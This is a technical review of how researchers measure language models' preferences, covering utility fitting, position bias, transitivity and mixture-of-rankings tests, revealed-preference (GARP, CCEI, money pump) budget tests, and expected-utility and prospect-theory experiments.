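P(*x* over *y*) = e<sup>*θ<sub>x</sub>*</sup> / (e<sup>*θ<sub>x</sub>*</sup> + e<sup>*θ<sub>y</sub>*</sup>).

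The probability of choosing one option over another depends only on the gap between their scores. A gap of 1 gives the higher-scoring option a 73 percent chance of being chosen, and a gap of 2 gives it an 88 percent chance. The Elo rating system in chess uses the same formula, with a gap of 1 equal to about 174 Elo points.

Mazeika and colleagues fitted the Thurstone version to choices from 18 open and 5 proprietary models. The 500 outcomes make 124,750 pairs, too many to ask about, so an algorithm mainly chose pairs of outcomes with similar estimated utilities and the fewest earlier comparisons. The researchers usually sent each prompt ten times at a temperature of 1. The fitted utilities predicted the preferences of larger models more accurately than those of smaller ones. Simple probes could also estimate the utilities from the models' internal activity, more accurately in larger models.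 On open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models named their highest-utility option more than 60 percent of the time.

Mazeika and colleagues conclude from this that value systems emerge in language models as they scale. The fit supports the narrower claim that one list of scores summarises most of a large model's answers to this kind of question, but it does not show where the scores come from. Larger models also had more similar utilities, which the researchers suspect is because their training data overlaps.

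"Utility Engineering" is most often quoted for its finding that GPT-4o would trade roughly ten lives in the United States for one in Japan. The paper fits the utility of saving *N* lives in each country as *a* ln *N* + *b*. If two countries have the same *a*, the exchange rate between them is e raised to the power of the gap in *b* divided by *a*. A large exchange rate can therefore come from a modest preference. With *a* at 0.3, a gap of 0.7 gives a rate of about ten to one, but if each utility had a standard deviation of 1, the model would choose one country's citizen over the other's only 69 percent of the time.

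Forcing a model to choose may even create its preference for some countries over others. *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025) reports a retest of the same countries using rating scales with and without a neutral midpoint. Scores were more uniform across countries with the midpoint, while a hierarchy appeared without it. A consistent ranking, like a cycle, can therefore result from the test format.

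### Position bias and apparent indifference

Many models tend to choose an option because of its position in the prompt. Mazeika and colleagues therefore asked about each pair in both orders and averaged the results. A model that always answers "A" is then recorded as choosing each outcome half the time, which the utility model represents as indifference.

Asked to choose between $3,000 and a car, GPT-4o answered "A" regardless of which option came first. It took the money in both orders when the sum was $10,000, and the car in both orders when it was $1,000. The researchers who ran this test infer that GPT-4o had a sensible ranking and always picked "A" to express indifference when the options were close in value. Across many models, averaging the two orders also made the fitted utilities better at predicting choices left out of the fit. The results in *The Innate Economic Preferences of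 Language Models* (2026) fit this account too, since position bias was concentrated where the two options were close in utility.

All of this evidence would fit equally well if first place added a bonus to an option's score. The bonus would decide close cases but not those with large differences, as with the car. Averaging would improve the fit by cancelling the bonus, whether or not the model is indifferent, but it can also hide a real preference. If *x* has a Bradley-Terry lead of 1 and the bonus is 4, the model picks *x* 99 percent of the time when *x* comes first and 5 percent of the time when it comes second. The average is 52 percent, compared with 73 percent if there were no bonus.

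Improving one option very slightly can separate the two explanations. A chooser who is indifferent between $3,000 and the car should take the money at $3,001. A chooser with a large first-place bonus will keep picking whatever comes first until the improvement outweighs the bonus. The car example has only three widely spaced sums, so it cannot distinguish these cases.

In *A Cue's Hidden Price* (2026), a study of AI shopping agents, every model almost always picked the first-listed product when prices were equal, and how much extra it would pay for that product depended on its sensitivity to price. The paper warns that choosing a product half the time across both orders does not show indifference, because an agent that always takes the first product produces the same result. Such order effects are common. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) re-examined 27 runs in which models chose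 between texts by people and texts by models, and found that order alone decided between 8 and 84 percent of the items in a run, with a median of 40 percent.

Averaging the results from both orders is a reasonable way to estimate which option ranks higher, but a poor measure of how strong the preference is. If testers also report how often the answer changes when the options swap places, readers can tell whether the model is indifferent between the options or habitually picks by position.

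### When models must do the task they choose

Position bias also affects the claim that preferences become more coherent as models improve. In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) tested that claim on 20 models with a stricter method, in which the model wrote its choice on the first line and then had to carry out the task it picked. In one experiment, the model chose between questions from Quora and some synthetic ones, then answered the one it preferred. In another, it chose between work assignments from GDPval, a collection of occupational tasks, and began the work. The researchers cut the GDPval answers off at 300 tokens to save money, but the models did not know this when they chose.

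Each model saw 900 pairs of questions and 720 pairs of occupational tasks. The order was randomised, so a model that always picks the first option is in effect choosing between the tasks at random and should produce cycles about 25 percent of the time.

On the Quora questions, more capable models had fewer cycles, with a correlation of −0.67 between capability and the cycle rate. Wang and colleagues then removed the models whose position bias was at least 200 Elo points, enough to turn an even choice into a 76–24 split. The correlation for the remaining 14 models was −0.60, although the rank correlation fell to −0.43 and was no longer statistically significant. On occupational tasks, the correlation among the 13 models left after removing the biased ones was only −0.25, which could easily be due to chance.

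The position biases were often very large. On occupational tasks, Llama 3.3 70B favoured the first option by 964 points. Mistral Large favoured it by 716, slightly more than the bonus in the worked example above. Claude Sonnet 4.5 favoured the second option by 639. Models that reason before answering had much smaller biases on average, so part of the apparent growth in coherence may be a decline in position bias.

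The trend on occupational tasks may be real despite the weakened correlation. Five of the seven excluded models were among the least capable, so removing them reduced both the range of capability and the number of models. Either change makes a trend harder to detect.

Wang and colleagues regard the unfiltered results as more representative because they consider intransitive choices incoherent, whether they come from position bias or from an inconsistent utility function. This reasoning is right for anyone who relies on the choices, but it is less convincing as support for their claim that stronger models have more determinate preferences over tasks, since a model can stop habitually picking the first option without acquiring any new preference. For individual preferences, they reduce this problem by estimating position bias separately and removing it from the scores. Those scores show strong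 patterns. For example, nearly every model preferred questions designed to elicit the kind of text models write when they can write anything.

### A test for any single ordering

Fitting one list of scores assumes that cycles are noise. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, tested this assumption on seven open models. The models compared 50 items in each of four tasks: which US city has more people, which isotope has the longer half-life, which joke is funnier, and which of two people a runaway car should hit. The last task comes from the Moral Machine, an online experiment on the ethics of self-driving cars. The researchers asked about every pair in both orders, with four prompt wordings and random letters as option labels.

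The test uses strong stochastic transitivity. If a model picks A over B at least half the time, and B over C at least half the time, it must pick A over C at least as often as the larger of those two rates. For example, if it picks A over B 70 percent of the time and B over C 80 percent of the time, it must pick A over C at least 80 percent of the time.

Any random utility model with the same noise for every option obeys this rule, because the probability of picking one option over another rises with the gap between their scores. If A scores at least as high as B, and B at least as high as C, the gap between A and C is at least as large as each of the other two gaps. The probability of picking A over C must therefore be at least as large as the probability of picking A over B and that of picking B over C. This holds whatever the shape of the noise, so a violation counts against all of these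 models.

Real data break the rule now and then by chance, so the size of the violations matters. Chawla and colleagues sorted each triple of items by how often each item won overall, then computed the shortfall

max(max(*p*<sub>AB</sub>, *p*<sub>BC</sub>) − *p*<sub>AC</sub>, 0)

and averaged it over all triples. If A beat C only 60 percent of the time in the example above, the shortfall would be 0.20. To find out how much shortfall chance would produce, they fitted a curve in which an item's probability of winning rises with its lead in overall win rate, and simulated 1,000 sets of choices from it.

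The real shortfall was larger than the simulated ones in nearly every combination of model and task. For example, GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly favoured sacrificing the old woman rather than the athlete. Mixing several prompts could create such patterns, so the researchers repeated the analysis within each combination of prompt wording and presentation order, and the excess remained in all of them. Its typical size ranged from a negligible 0.0002 for Qwen 3.6 35B on city populations to 0.092, or about nine percentage points per triple, for OLMo 3 7B on the Moral Machine.

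This is strong evidence against one ranking with equal noise, but it does not rule out the model used by Mazeika and colleagues, which allows each option its own variance and can break the rule. For example, if options A, B and C have mean utilities of 2, 1 and 0 and standard deviations of 0.5, 0.5 and 5, A beats B 92 percent of the time and B beats C 58 percent of the time, but A beats C only 65 percent of the time because C's utility varies so much. Their model cannot produce a majority cycle like the one with the athlete, because the option with the higher mean always wins more than half the time.

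The other gap is that holding the order fixed does not remove position bias. Each fixed-order condition always put the lower-numbered item first or always put it second. Suppose jokes 1, 2 and 3 have scores of 0, 1 and 2, and first place adds 1.5. If the lower-numbered joke always comes first, joke 1 beats joke 2 by 1.5 to 1, joke 2 beats joke 3 by 2.5 to 2, and joke 3 beats joke 1 by 2 to 1.5. These preferences form a cycle even though the underlying scores give a single ranking and the bonus is constant. The main analysis avoids this problem by balancing the two orders, but it pools the prompt wordings. A model with a first-place bonus and a ranking that shifted with the wording could therefore fail both analyses. Averaging the two orders within a single wording would rule out both causes.

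### Several orderings in one model

Chawla and colleagues propose that a model contains several transitive rankings and uses different ones for different answers. The idea comes from voting theory. Ramon Llull noticed in the thirteenth century that a majority's preferences can be inconsistent even when each voter's are consistent, and the Marquis de Condorcet formalised the paradox in 1785.

Suppose a model uses each of these rankings a third of the time:

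- A over B over C
- B over C over A
- C over A over B

A model's majority choices can form a cycle even when every ranking behind them is consistent. Suppose the model answers each question using one of three rankings, chosen at random with equal probability: A > B > C, B > C > A, and C > A > B. Two of the three put A above B, two put B above C, and two put C above A. The model therefore picks A over B, B over C, and C over A, each with probability 2/3.

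At most two of the statements "A over B", "B over C" and "C over A" can be true in a single ranking, so under any mixture of rankings their probabilities add up to at most 2. In the example, they add up to exactly 2. If a model showed each of these preferences 70 percent of the time, the probabilities would add up to 2.1, and no mixture of rankings could account for them.

To look for such rankings, Chawla and colleagues fitted a mixture of Bradley-Terry models. The model first picks ranking *k* with probability *π<sub>k</sub>*, then chooses option *i* over option *j* with probability

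*α<sub>k</sub>*/2 + (1 − *α<sub>k</sub>*) e<sup>*θ<sub>ik</sub>*</sup> / (e<sup>*θ<sub>ik</sub>*</sup> + e<sup>*θ<sub>jk</sub>*</sup>).

Here *α<sub>k</sub>* is the chance that it flips a coin instead of following the ranking. They allowed up to five rankings and summarised the result as an effective number of rankings, e raised to the entropy −Σ *π<sub>k</sub>* ln *π<sub>k</sub>*. Three equally common rankings give 3, and a 90–10 split between two gives about 1.4. The table gives their estimates, and asterisks mark those where the fit converged poorly.

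| Model | Moral Machine | Half-lives | Jokes | City populations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 14B | 4.89 | 4.08 | 1.64* | 2.99 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 3.86 | 1.99 | 2.00 | 2.18 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.93 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 1.00 | 1.00 | 3.12 | 1.00 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 2.43 | 1.00 | 3.49* | 4.86 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 2.81* | 4.48 | 1.88 | 3.03 |
| Qwen 3.6 35B | 2.85 | 2.97* | 1.00 | 1.11 |

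In eight of the 28 cases, one ranking was enough for the mixture model. The theory has trouble explaining some of these cases, because the language models had clearly failed the test for a single ordering. For example, OLMo 3 7B needed only one ranking on half-lives, even though its excess shortfall there was about 0.077, among the largest on any task. Something other than multiple rankings must have caused those violations, possibly position bias in the fixed-order data.

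A mixture of five rankings has many more parameters than a single ranking, so it could fit better just because it is more flexible. Chawla and colleagues tested this by holding out a fifth of the pairs at a time and predicting them from the rest. In most cases, the mixture predicted them at least as well as a single ranking. Its advantage was largest on half-lives and the Moral Machine, and small or absent on jokes and city populations. The estimated numbers of rankings are less reliable than the predictions. In tests on artificial data, the method recovered up to four rankings well but did worse with five, and several of the estimates are close to five.

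The meaning of the rankings also varies. On the Moral Machine, human answers split into one ranking that protects children and pregnant women, with a weight of 59 percent, another that protects doctors and executives, with 26 percent, and a small remainder. Gemma 4 31B had a single ranking that resembled the first, while Gemma 3 12B's rankings matched neither. These could reasonably be read as different moral outlooks. On city populations, however, DeepSeek-R1 14B put Denver, the nineteenth largest US city, third in two of its rankings and forty-first in its main one. That looks like confusion about one city rather than a plurality of views.

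The Denver case also shows that multiple rankings are hard to distinguish from unusual noise. If a model's estimate for one item jumps between very high and very low, independently of its other estimates, its choices can violate strong stochastic transitivity without any shared change of outlook. Noise that differs in shape from item to item can even cause majority cycles. For example, a model's estimates for three items could vary like independent rolls of three dice, the first with faces 2, 4 and 9, the second with 1, 6 and 8, and the third with 3, 5 and 7, each face equally likely. The first would then beat the second, the second would beat the third, and the third would beat the first, each five times in nine. Chawla and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot distinguish multiple rankings from noise that is correlated across comparisons, and that nothing outside the choices has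 yet confirmed the rankings they infer.

### Moral principles and dollar amounts

A later experiment found much less support for mixtures. In *Do large language models rank moral values?*, Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026) gave five models pairs of short scenarios and asked which was morally worse. Each scenario violated one of seven principles, such as loyalty, fairness or physical care. They read the probability of each answer from the model's next-token distribution, so random sampling could not cause a failure. The five models, six levels of severity and two presentation orders gave 60 sets of 21 choices.

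In 36 of the 60 sets, the model leaned the same way as some single ranking on every pair. It did so with at least 90 percent probability on every pair in only 8 sets. Only 13 sets were compatible with a mixture of rankings, fewer than the 36 because a mixture restricts the size of the probabilities as well as their direction. If a model always picks A over B and always picks B over C, every ranking in the mixture must put A above C, so the model must always pick A over C. If it picks A over C only half the time, it still leans consistently with one ranking but fits no mixture.

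Position mattered here too. Reversing the order of the scenarios changed the ranking or the pattern of violations in 26 of 30 cases. In one case, Grok's ranking of the seven principles almost reversed. Each of the 60 sets used only one presentation order, so a bias toward the option shown first could have caused some of the failures, as in the joke example. All five models also answered without reasoning first, and reasoning might have made their choices more stable.

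Wasson and colleagues then averaged each model's choices over severity levels and orders, as many studies of AI morality do. For four of the five models, the averaged choices fitted both a single ranking and a mixture. All four ranked physical care as most important and loyalty last or nearly last, much as most people do. But for GPT-5.2, DeepSeek and Grok, the averaged ranking matched none of the rankings in the separate sets. Gemini's averaged choices fitted a mixture, although none of its 12 sets did.

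The researchers call the averaged rankings an artefact, but whether they are depends partly on the purpose of averaging. Cancelling position bias is a good reason to average, and the result may describe a general tendency that no single set shows clearly. But averaging also pulls conflicting probabilities towards one half, where the mixture test is easiest to pass. A model that answered 50–50 to everything would fit a mixture perfectly, so passing after averaging is weak evidence that any ranking guided the individual choices.

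A model with a stable ranking of options can still be inconsistent about how much more one option is worth than another. Suppose it values A at $10 more than B, B at $10 more than C, and A at $50 more than C. The ranking is transitive, but the first two amounts imply that A is worth only $20 more than C. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, tested for such conflicts using flights, apartments and hotel rooms. They described a customer's tastes and asked six models for the most that customer would pay for an item. Separately, they asked how much the price of one offer would have to change before the customer was indifferent between it and another.

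The two kinds of answer should agree. If a traveller would pay up to $400 for a flight listed at $350 and up to $300 for one listed at $280, the first is $50 below the traveller's limit and the second is $20 below, so the second would have to become $30 cheaper to be as good a deal. Ford and colleagues asked each question 15 times and compared the averages. Depending on the model, the results of the two methods differed by more than sampling error in 42 to 88 percent of comparisons. In 2 to 13 percent, the preferred offer clearly differed between the methods.

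For every model, at least four of the nine groups of questions had average answers that no assignment of dollar values could fit. The remaining error was 2 to 6 percent of typical prices for flights and apartments, and 19 to 45 percent for hotels. The models were estimating what a described person would pay, so these results show how the models judge someone else's preferences. The results still matter for Mazeika and colleagues' exchange rates, because a rate of ten to one depends on the sizes of utilities as well as their order.

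### What a cycle can mean

A tester who finds a cycle can narrow down its cause by repeating the three questions. If the cycle arose by chance, the majority answers should eventually fit a ranking. Distinguishing a weak preference, such as 55 percent, from an even split takes roughly 400 answers, so the usual 20 per pair in Mazeika and colleagues' experiments could easily miss it. Repeating the questions at a temperature near zero does not help, because the model may return the same cycle every time.

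If the cycle disappears when the tester averages both presentation orders, position bias is the likely cause. If the model marks some of the pairs as ties once the prompt allows it, the forced choice has probably turned indifference into apparent preferences. A cycle that survives both checks could come from a mix of several rankings, provided the probabilities of its three choices add up to no more than 2. Above that limit, either the model's evaluation of at least one option must depend on the option it is paired with, or the test must still contain an uncontrolled effect.

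The cause of a model's inconsistent choices makes little difference to someone who profits by charging it for swaps, because even a model with one firm ranking and a 10 percent error rate will sometimes pay to move to a worse option and then pay again to move back. Learning what the model values depends much more on the cause. If the inconsistency is noise around one ranking, there is still a ranking to find, and if it comes from position bias, a better test might recover one. If the model has several rankings, their average may describe an order of priorities that it never follows in any single answer.

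## Choices from budgets and choices under risk

A tester learns more from a purchase on a budget than from a single choice between two options, because the buyer passes over every other combination of goods that the same money could have bought. Paul Samuelson proposed the first consistency test for purchases in 1938. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes how researchers now apply such tests to language models. They give a model some money or points, state the prices of two or more goods, ask how it would divide the sum, and then repeat the question at other prices.

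### GARP and Afriat's theorem

Let *x<sub>t</sub>* be the bundle of goods that the model buys on occasion *t*, and *p<sub>t</sub>* · *x* the cost of a bundle *x* at that occasion's prices. If *p<sub>t</sub>* · *x<sub>s</sub>* ≤ *p<sub>t</sub>* · *x<sub>t</sub>*, the model could have afforded *x<sub>s</sub>* when it bought *x<sub>t</sub>*, so it revealed a preference for *x<sub>t</sub>* over *x<sub>s</sub>*. The preference is strict if *x<sub>s</sub>* would have cost less, because the model could have bought *x<sub>s</sub>* and something extra. Revealed preferences can form a chain from A to C, in which A is preferred to B and B to C. The Generalized Axiom of Revealed Preference (GARP) requires that if a chain leads from *x<sub>t</sub>* to *x<sub>s</sub>*, the purchase of *x<sub>s</sub>* does not reveal a strict preference for *x<sub>s</sub>* over *x<sub>t</sub>*.

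Suppose a model buys more of the more expensive good each time, choosing 2 units of the first good and 4 of the second at prices (1, 2), then 4 and 2 at prices (2, 1). Each bundle costs 10 when the model buys it, and the other bundle would have cost 8. The first purchase reveals a strict preference for (2, 4) over (4, 2), and the second reveals the opposite, so the choices violate GARP.

Sydney Afriat proved in 1967 that a finite set of purchases satisfies GARP if and only if some continuous, concave and increasing utility function fits it, meaning that every chosen bundle has at least as much utility as anything else the model could have afforded. The proof uses a set of inequalities. GARP holds exactly when there are numbers *u<sub>t</sub>* and positive numbers *λ<sub>t</sub>* such that, for every pair of purchases,

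*u<sub>s</sub>* ≤ *u<sub>t</sub>* + *λ<sub>t</sub>*(*p<sub>t</sub>* · *x<sub>s</sub>* − *p<sub>t</sub>* · *x<sub>t</sub>*).

These numbers are enough to build a utility function. Let the utility of any bundle *x* be the smallest value, over all occasions *t*, of *u<sub>t</sub>* + *λ<sub>t</sub>*(*p<sub>t</sub>* · *x* − *p<sub>t</sub>* · *x<sub>t</sub>*). The inequalities ensure that *x<sub>t</sub>* has utility *u<sub>t</sub>*. Any other bundle that the model could have afforded on occasion *t* costs no more than *x<sub>t</sub>*, so its utility is at most *u<sub>t</sub>*.

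In the example, the inequalities require *u*<sub>2</sub> ≤ *u*<sub>1</sub> − 2*λ*<sub>1</sub> and *u*<sub>1</sub> ≤ *u*<sub>2</sub> − 2*λ*<sub>2</sub>. Adding them gives 0 ≤ −2(*λ*<sub>1</sub> + *λ*<sub>2</sub>), which is impossible because *λ*<sub>1</sub> and *λ*<sub>2</sub> are positive, so no utility function fits the two purchases.

### The CCEI

GARP either holds or fails, so researchers usually report how close a set of purchases comes to satisfying it. *Revealed preference and revealed preference cycles* (2024) calls the Critical Cost Efficiency Index (CCEI) arguably the most common measure. The CCEI relaxes GARP by counting a comparison only if the rejected bundle would have cost at most a fraction *e* of what the model spent. The index is the upper limit of the values of *e*, up to 1, at which the contradictions disappear. In the example, each rejected bundle would have cost 80 percent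 of what the model spent, so both comparisons no longer count once *e* is below 0.8, and the CCEI is 0.8.

Studies often describe a CCEI of 0.8 as wasting 20 percent of one's income. Echenique (2021), in *On the meaning of the Critical Cost Efficiency Index*, objects that waste implies a goal the buyer could have reached for less money, but no utility function fits the purchases, so none can define that goal. A CCEI of 0.8 means only that some utility function ranks each chosen bundle at least as high as any bundle that would have cost less than 80 percent of the money spent. There is also no natural threshold for a good score. The economist Hal Varian suggested 0.95 for what he called "sentimental reasons", by analogy with statistical significance.

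### GPT-3.5 and its rule for dividing points

In the best-known budget test of a language model, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2023, *The Emergence of Economic Rationality of GPT*) had GPT-3.5 divide 100 points between two goods at 25 randomly generated sets of prices. The goods were two risky assets in one version, money today and money in a month in another, money for the chooser and money for a stranger in a third, and meat and tomatoes in a fourth. The researchers ran each version 100 times and gave the same tasks to 347 people.

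GPT-3.5's average CCEI was between 0.997 and 0.999 in the four domains, compared with 0.963 to 0.985 for people. Between 81 and 95 of the 100 runs in each domain satisfied GARP exactly. Later models have also scored highly on the risk version. *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2025) reports averages from 0.953 to 1.000 for four models, although changes in wording and answer format lowered some scores.

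The result was not due to luck, because when Chen and colleagues simulated choosers who divided their points at random, 99.9 percent of them violated GARP. But a model could satisfy GARP at any prices by always putting 50 points on each good, since this rule maximises the product of the two quantities. To check that GPT-3.5 was not choosing mechanically, the researchers confirmed that it bought relatively less of a good as its price rose, with rank correlations from −0.95 to −0.99. This check does not rule out the even split, which produces a correlation of −1 because 50 points buy less of a more expensive good.

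The preferences that Chen and colleagues estimated for GPT-3.5 suggest another simple rule, which is to divide the points in the ratio of the two exchange rates. In every domain, the weight on the first good was between 0.50 and 0.52, and the exponent that sets the curvature of the utility function was between 0.46 and 0.52. A chooser with both at exactly 0.5 maximises √*x*<sub>A</sub> + √*x*<sub>B</sub>. If one point buys *r*<sub>A</sub> units of good A or *r*<sub>B</sub> units of good B, this chooser divides the points in the ratio *r*<sub>A</sub> to *r*<sub>B</sub>. The prompt stated both exchange rates, so a model could produce the same answers by copying their ratio, whether the goods were meat and tomatoes or its own income and a stranger's. People distinguished between the domains, for example by giving their own payment a weight of 0.74 when sharing with a stranger.

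Such a rule is still consistent, which is all Afriat's theorem requires. But the near-identical estimates make it doubtful that the score reflects a considered view of time, fairness or food.

### Why two goods make a weak test

Andrews objects that Chen and colleagues used only two goods and relatively few budgets. With two goods, every inconsistency appears as a contradiction between some pair of purchases, as in the worked example. The test therefore cannot find a chooser whose preferences form a cycle across three or more purchases without any two contradicting each other, which can happen with three or more goods. Andrews sees little reason to keep the tests so small, because models, unlike people, do not tire of answering hundreds of budget questions.

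The choice of prices also affects the result. Echenique imagines a consumer with two personalities, one that spends nearly everything on the second good and another that spends nearly everything on the third. The consumer's purchases have a CCEI of about 0.2 under one pair of price lists, but satisfy GARP under another pair made by rearranging the same prices. Random choosers would fail both tests equally often, so checking the budgets against random choice would not reveal the difference.

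The CCEI can also miss how often preferences change. Echenique compares Alice, who follows one set of preferences in nine periods out of ten and a second set in the rest, with Bob, who alternates between the same two sets. Alice is more stable, but both have a CCEI of 0.8 because the worst contradiction alone determines the score.

### A perfect score despite a violation, and the money pump

The CCEI can equal 1 even when GARP fails. Suppose the second purchase in the worked example had been (4, 3). At the first prices, (4, 3) and (2, 4) both cost 10, so the first purchase reveals a weak preference for (2, 4). At the second prices, (4, 3) costs 11 and (2, 4) costs only 8, so the second purchase reveals a strict preference for (4, 3), and GARP fails. But any *e* below 1 eliminates the first comparison and with it the contradiction, so the CCEI is 1.

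Andrews proves that drawing prices at random from a continuous range removes this problem. Exact ties then have probability zero, provided the model spends its whole budget and each answer depends only on that question's prices and income. Asking each question in a separate session helps to meet the last condition.

Another solution is to use the money pump index from *The Money Pump as a Measure of Revealed Preference Violations* (Echenique, Lee and Shum, 2011), which measures how much money a trader could extract from an inconsistent buyer. In the original example, the trader buys (4, 2) for 8 at the first prices and sells it to the model for 10 at the second, then buys (2, 4) for 8 at the second prices and sells it for 10 at the first. The profit is 4 out of the 20 that the model spends, so the index is 0.2. With (4, 3) as the second purchase, the profit is 3 out of 21, so the index is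 0.14 even though the CCEI is 1.

The CCEI and the money pump index can also disagree about how severe a violation is, because the CCEI depends on the weakest comparison in a cycle, while the money pump index adds up all of them. Echenique gives a pair of purchases with a CCEI of 0.8, the same as in the worked example, but a trader could extract 35 percent of the spending, compared with 20 percent in that example.

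The money pump index can jump when a purchase changes only slightly. If the model had bought (4, 3.01) instead of (4, 3), the bundle would have cost 10.02 at the first prices, more than the model spent. GARP would then hold, and the index would drop from 0.14 to zero. Andrews considers such jumps unappealing in a penalty for training models, and the CCEI doesn't have them. The money pump index also needs a way to combine cycles when the data contain many. Smeulders, Cherchye and colleagues, in *The Money Pump as a Measure of Revealed Preference Violations*, a comment on the original paper, show that the mean and median over all cycles are computationally hard to find, and recommend the largest and smallest instead. The choice of index made little difference for GPT-3.5, which Chen and colleagues found more consistent than people on the money pump index as well.

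### The four axioms of expected utility

One of the budget tasks involved risky assets, but GARP is a lenient standard for choices under risk. It requires only that some utility function fits the purchases, while expected utility theory also restricts how probabilities may enter. The classic version comes from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern and concerns lotteries, which are lists of outcomes with known probabilities. (When the odds are unknown, a test has to fit beliefs and utilities together.) There are four axioms. The first two are completeness and transitivity, which any ranking of options needs. The other two concern lotteries L, M and N and mixtures of them:

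- **Continuity.** If L is better than M and M is better than N, some mixture of L and N is exactly as good as M.
- **Independence.** L is at least as good as M if and only if a mixture of L with any third lottery N is at least as good as the same mixture of M with N.

Preferences satisfy all four axioms exactly when there is a utility function *u* such that the chooser always prefers the lottery with the higher average value of *u*.

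Independence is the axiom that people most famously break, in a pattern named after the economist Maurice Allais. Suppose a model prefers $30 for certain to an 80 percent chance of $40, and then has to choose between a 25 percent chance of $30 and a 20 percent chance of $40. Each new option amounts to a 25 percent chance of the corresponding original option, and otherwise nothing. Independence therefore requires the model to choose the 25 percent chance of $30.

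If it takes the 20 percent chance of $40 instead, no utility function can explain both choices. Let *u*(0) = 0. The first choice implies *u*(30) > 0.8*u*(40). The second implies 0.2*u*(40) > 0.25*u*(30), and multiplying by four gives 0.8*u*(40) > *u*(30), which contradicts the first inequality. A model that chose the $40 option both times, or the $30 option both times, would be consistent.

### Testing the axioms with and without reasoning

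Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Rationality*, wrote a set of prompts for each axiom and measured how often a model complied. To test completeness, they presented two options in both orders and required the same choice each time. To test transitivity, they asked the model to choose within each pair from a set of three options, including moral cases such as telling a lie that saves someone's life. To test continuity, they offered a choice between a certain $20 and a gamble paying either $30 or $10, raised the chance of $30 from 0 to 100 percent in steps of five points, and checked whether the model switched its choice exactly once. To test independence, they checked whether mixing the same lottery into both options reversed the choice.

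Across model families and sizes, models that reasoned before answering complied more with the rationality requirements than those that did not. Tak and colleagues found that models without reasoning often failed even basic requirements, and excluded these models from their main analysis of risk preferences. They conclude that using such models as economic agents is "fundamentally ungrounded".

The direction of this result is clear, but some of the tests do not isolate the axioms they are named after. The completeness test counts position bias as a violation, and reasoning models tend to have less position bias. No finite set of questions can refute continuity, because a chooser's preferences might either be continuous or jump between the probabilities tested. A chooser who switches back and forth as the chance of $30 rises violates a simpler rule, that a higher chance of the larger prize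 is preferable.

The prompts for continuity and independence also included an instruction to maximise monetary gain. In the published example for independence, the options are a 67 percent chance of $30 and a 67 percent chance of $20, each with $10 otherwise. The first is better for anyone who wants more money, including someone who makes the Allais choices. A high score on such items shows that a model can follow an instruction and compare amounts, but it is weak evidence of whether the model would violate independence when the options involve a trade-off.

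Tak and colleagues also measured risk preferences without telling the model what to maximise, mainly in Qwen3-4B. The model chose between a sure sum of $10 to $100 and a gamble whose expected value was up to 15 percent above or below that sum. With reasoning enabled, it switched sharply to the gamble once the gamble had the higher expected value. It also showed little loss aversion. But it strongly preferred a known 50 percent chance to a gamble with unknown odds. That preference alone could come from a pessimistic guess about the unknown odds. It would conflict with expected utility theory only if the model also preferred the known odds when the winning and losing outcomes were swapped.

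Telling the model to act as if it felt even mild fear made it refuse every gamble, but its compliance with the axioms fell only modestly. That is possible because someone who always takes the safe option can be perfectly consistent.

Reasoning may raise compliance by making models calculate, but a model's answer does not always follow from its written reasoning. When Tak and colleagues offered Qwen3-8B a choice between $20 and $30, it wrote that it could not receive money and should therefore say "Indifferent", but then chose the $30.

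### Twenty models and a risk-neutral benchmark

Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026), in *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, compared 20 models and 360 people with *economicus*, their name for an agent that always picks the option with the highest expected payoff. They used three pairs of gambles and described each gamble either by stating the probabilities or by listing 20 or 100 past outcomes. They also varied the order, whether the gambles were presented as gains or losses, and whether the prompt asked for an explanation.

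The models fell into two groups. The choice rates of three leading reasoning models, GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, correlated with those of *economicus* at 0.86 to 1. For conversational models such as GPT-4.1, the correlations were below 0.5, and choices depended heavily on order and presentation. Neither group closely resembled people. The highest correlation between people and any of the leading models was 0.42.

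Comparisons within model families suggest that the difference comes from training. The conversational Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct was in one group and its mathematical counterpart was in the other. Ge and colleagues infer that training in mathematical reasoning is the main cause. But they used only three pairs of gambles, so they cannot show that the same split would appear for very unlikely prizes or large losses.

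When given past outcomes instead of probabilities, all the models moved away from *economicus*, and the conversational ones moved much further. Sampling error may explain part of the shift. In the paper's illustration, a gamble with a 70 percent chance of $100 pays out in 15 of 20 past rounds, so even a model that averaged those results carefully would overestimate the gamble's value. Consistent with this, many models came closer to *economicus* with 100 outcomes than with 20.

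### Prospect theory in language models

People's choices often depart from expected utility theory, and Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky proposed prospect theory in 1979 to describe how. According to prospect theory, people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, dislike losses more than they like equal gains, and give small probabilities too much weight. They tend to avoid risk when they stand to gain and seek it when they stand to lose.

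In *An Analysis of AI Decision Under Risk*, Payne (2025) looked for this pattern in five models, two of which reasoned before answering. Each of seven stories had one version about gains and another about losses, and offered three options with the same expected value but different amounts of risk. In a sports story, the models chose the safest option 89 percent of the time when the game was tied and the riskiest 86 percent of the time when their team was behind. A story about changing careers had the opposite effect, with the models choosing the safest option 87 percent of the time when facing a loss but 42 percent when facing a gain. In a story about a business merger, the framing made little difference. When Payne gave GPT-4o and o3 purely mathematical versions of the choices, the framing effect disappeared.

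Payne concludes that prospect theory often predicts how models approach risk. The sports story, which produced the largest effect, is weak evidence for this. In the tied game, the safe option guaranteed a half-point lead with two minutes left, while the riskiest had a 75 percent chance of gaining nothing. The options had equal expected points but not equal expected utility for a coach who wants to win the title, so such a coach could reasonably take the guaranteed lead. In the other version the team was 15 points behind, so the two versions differed in the situation as well as the framing.

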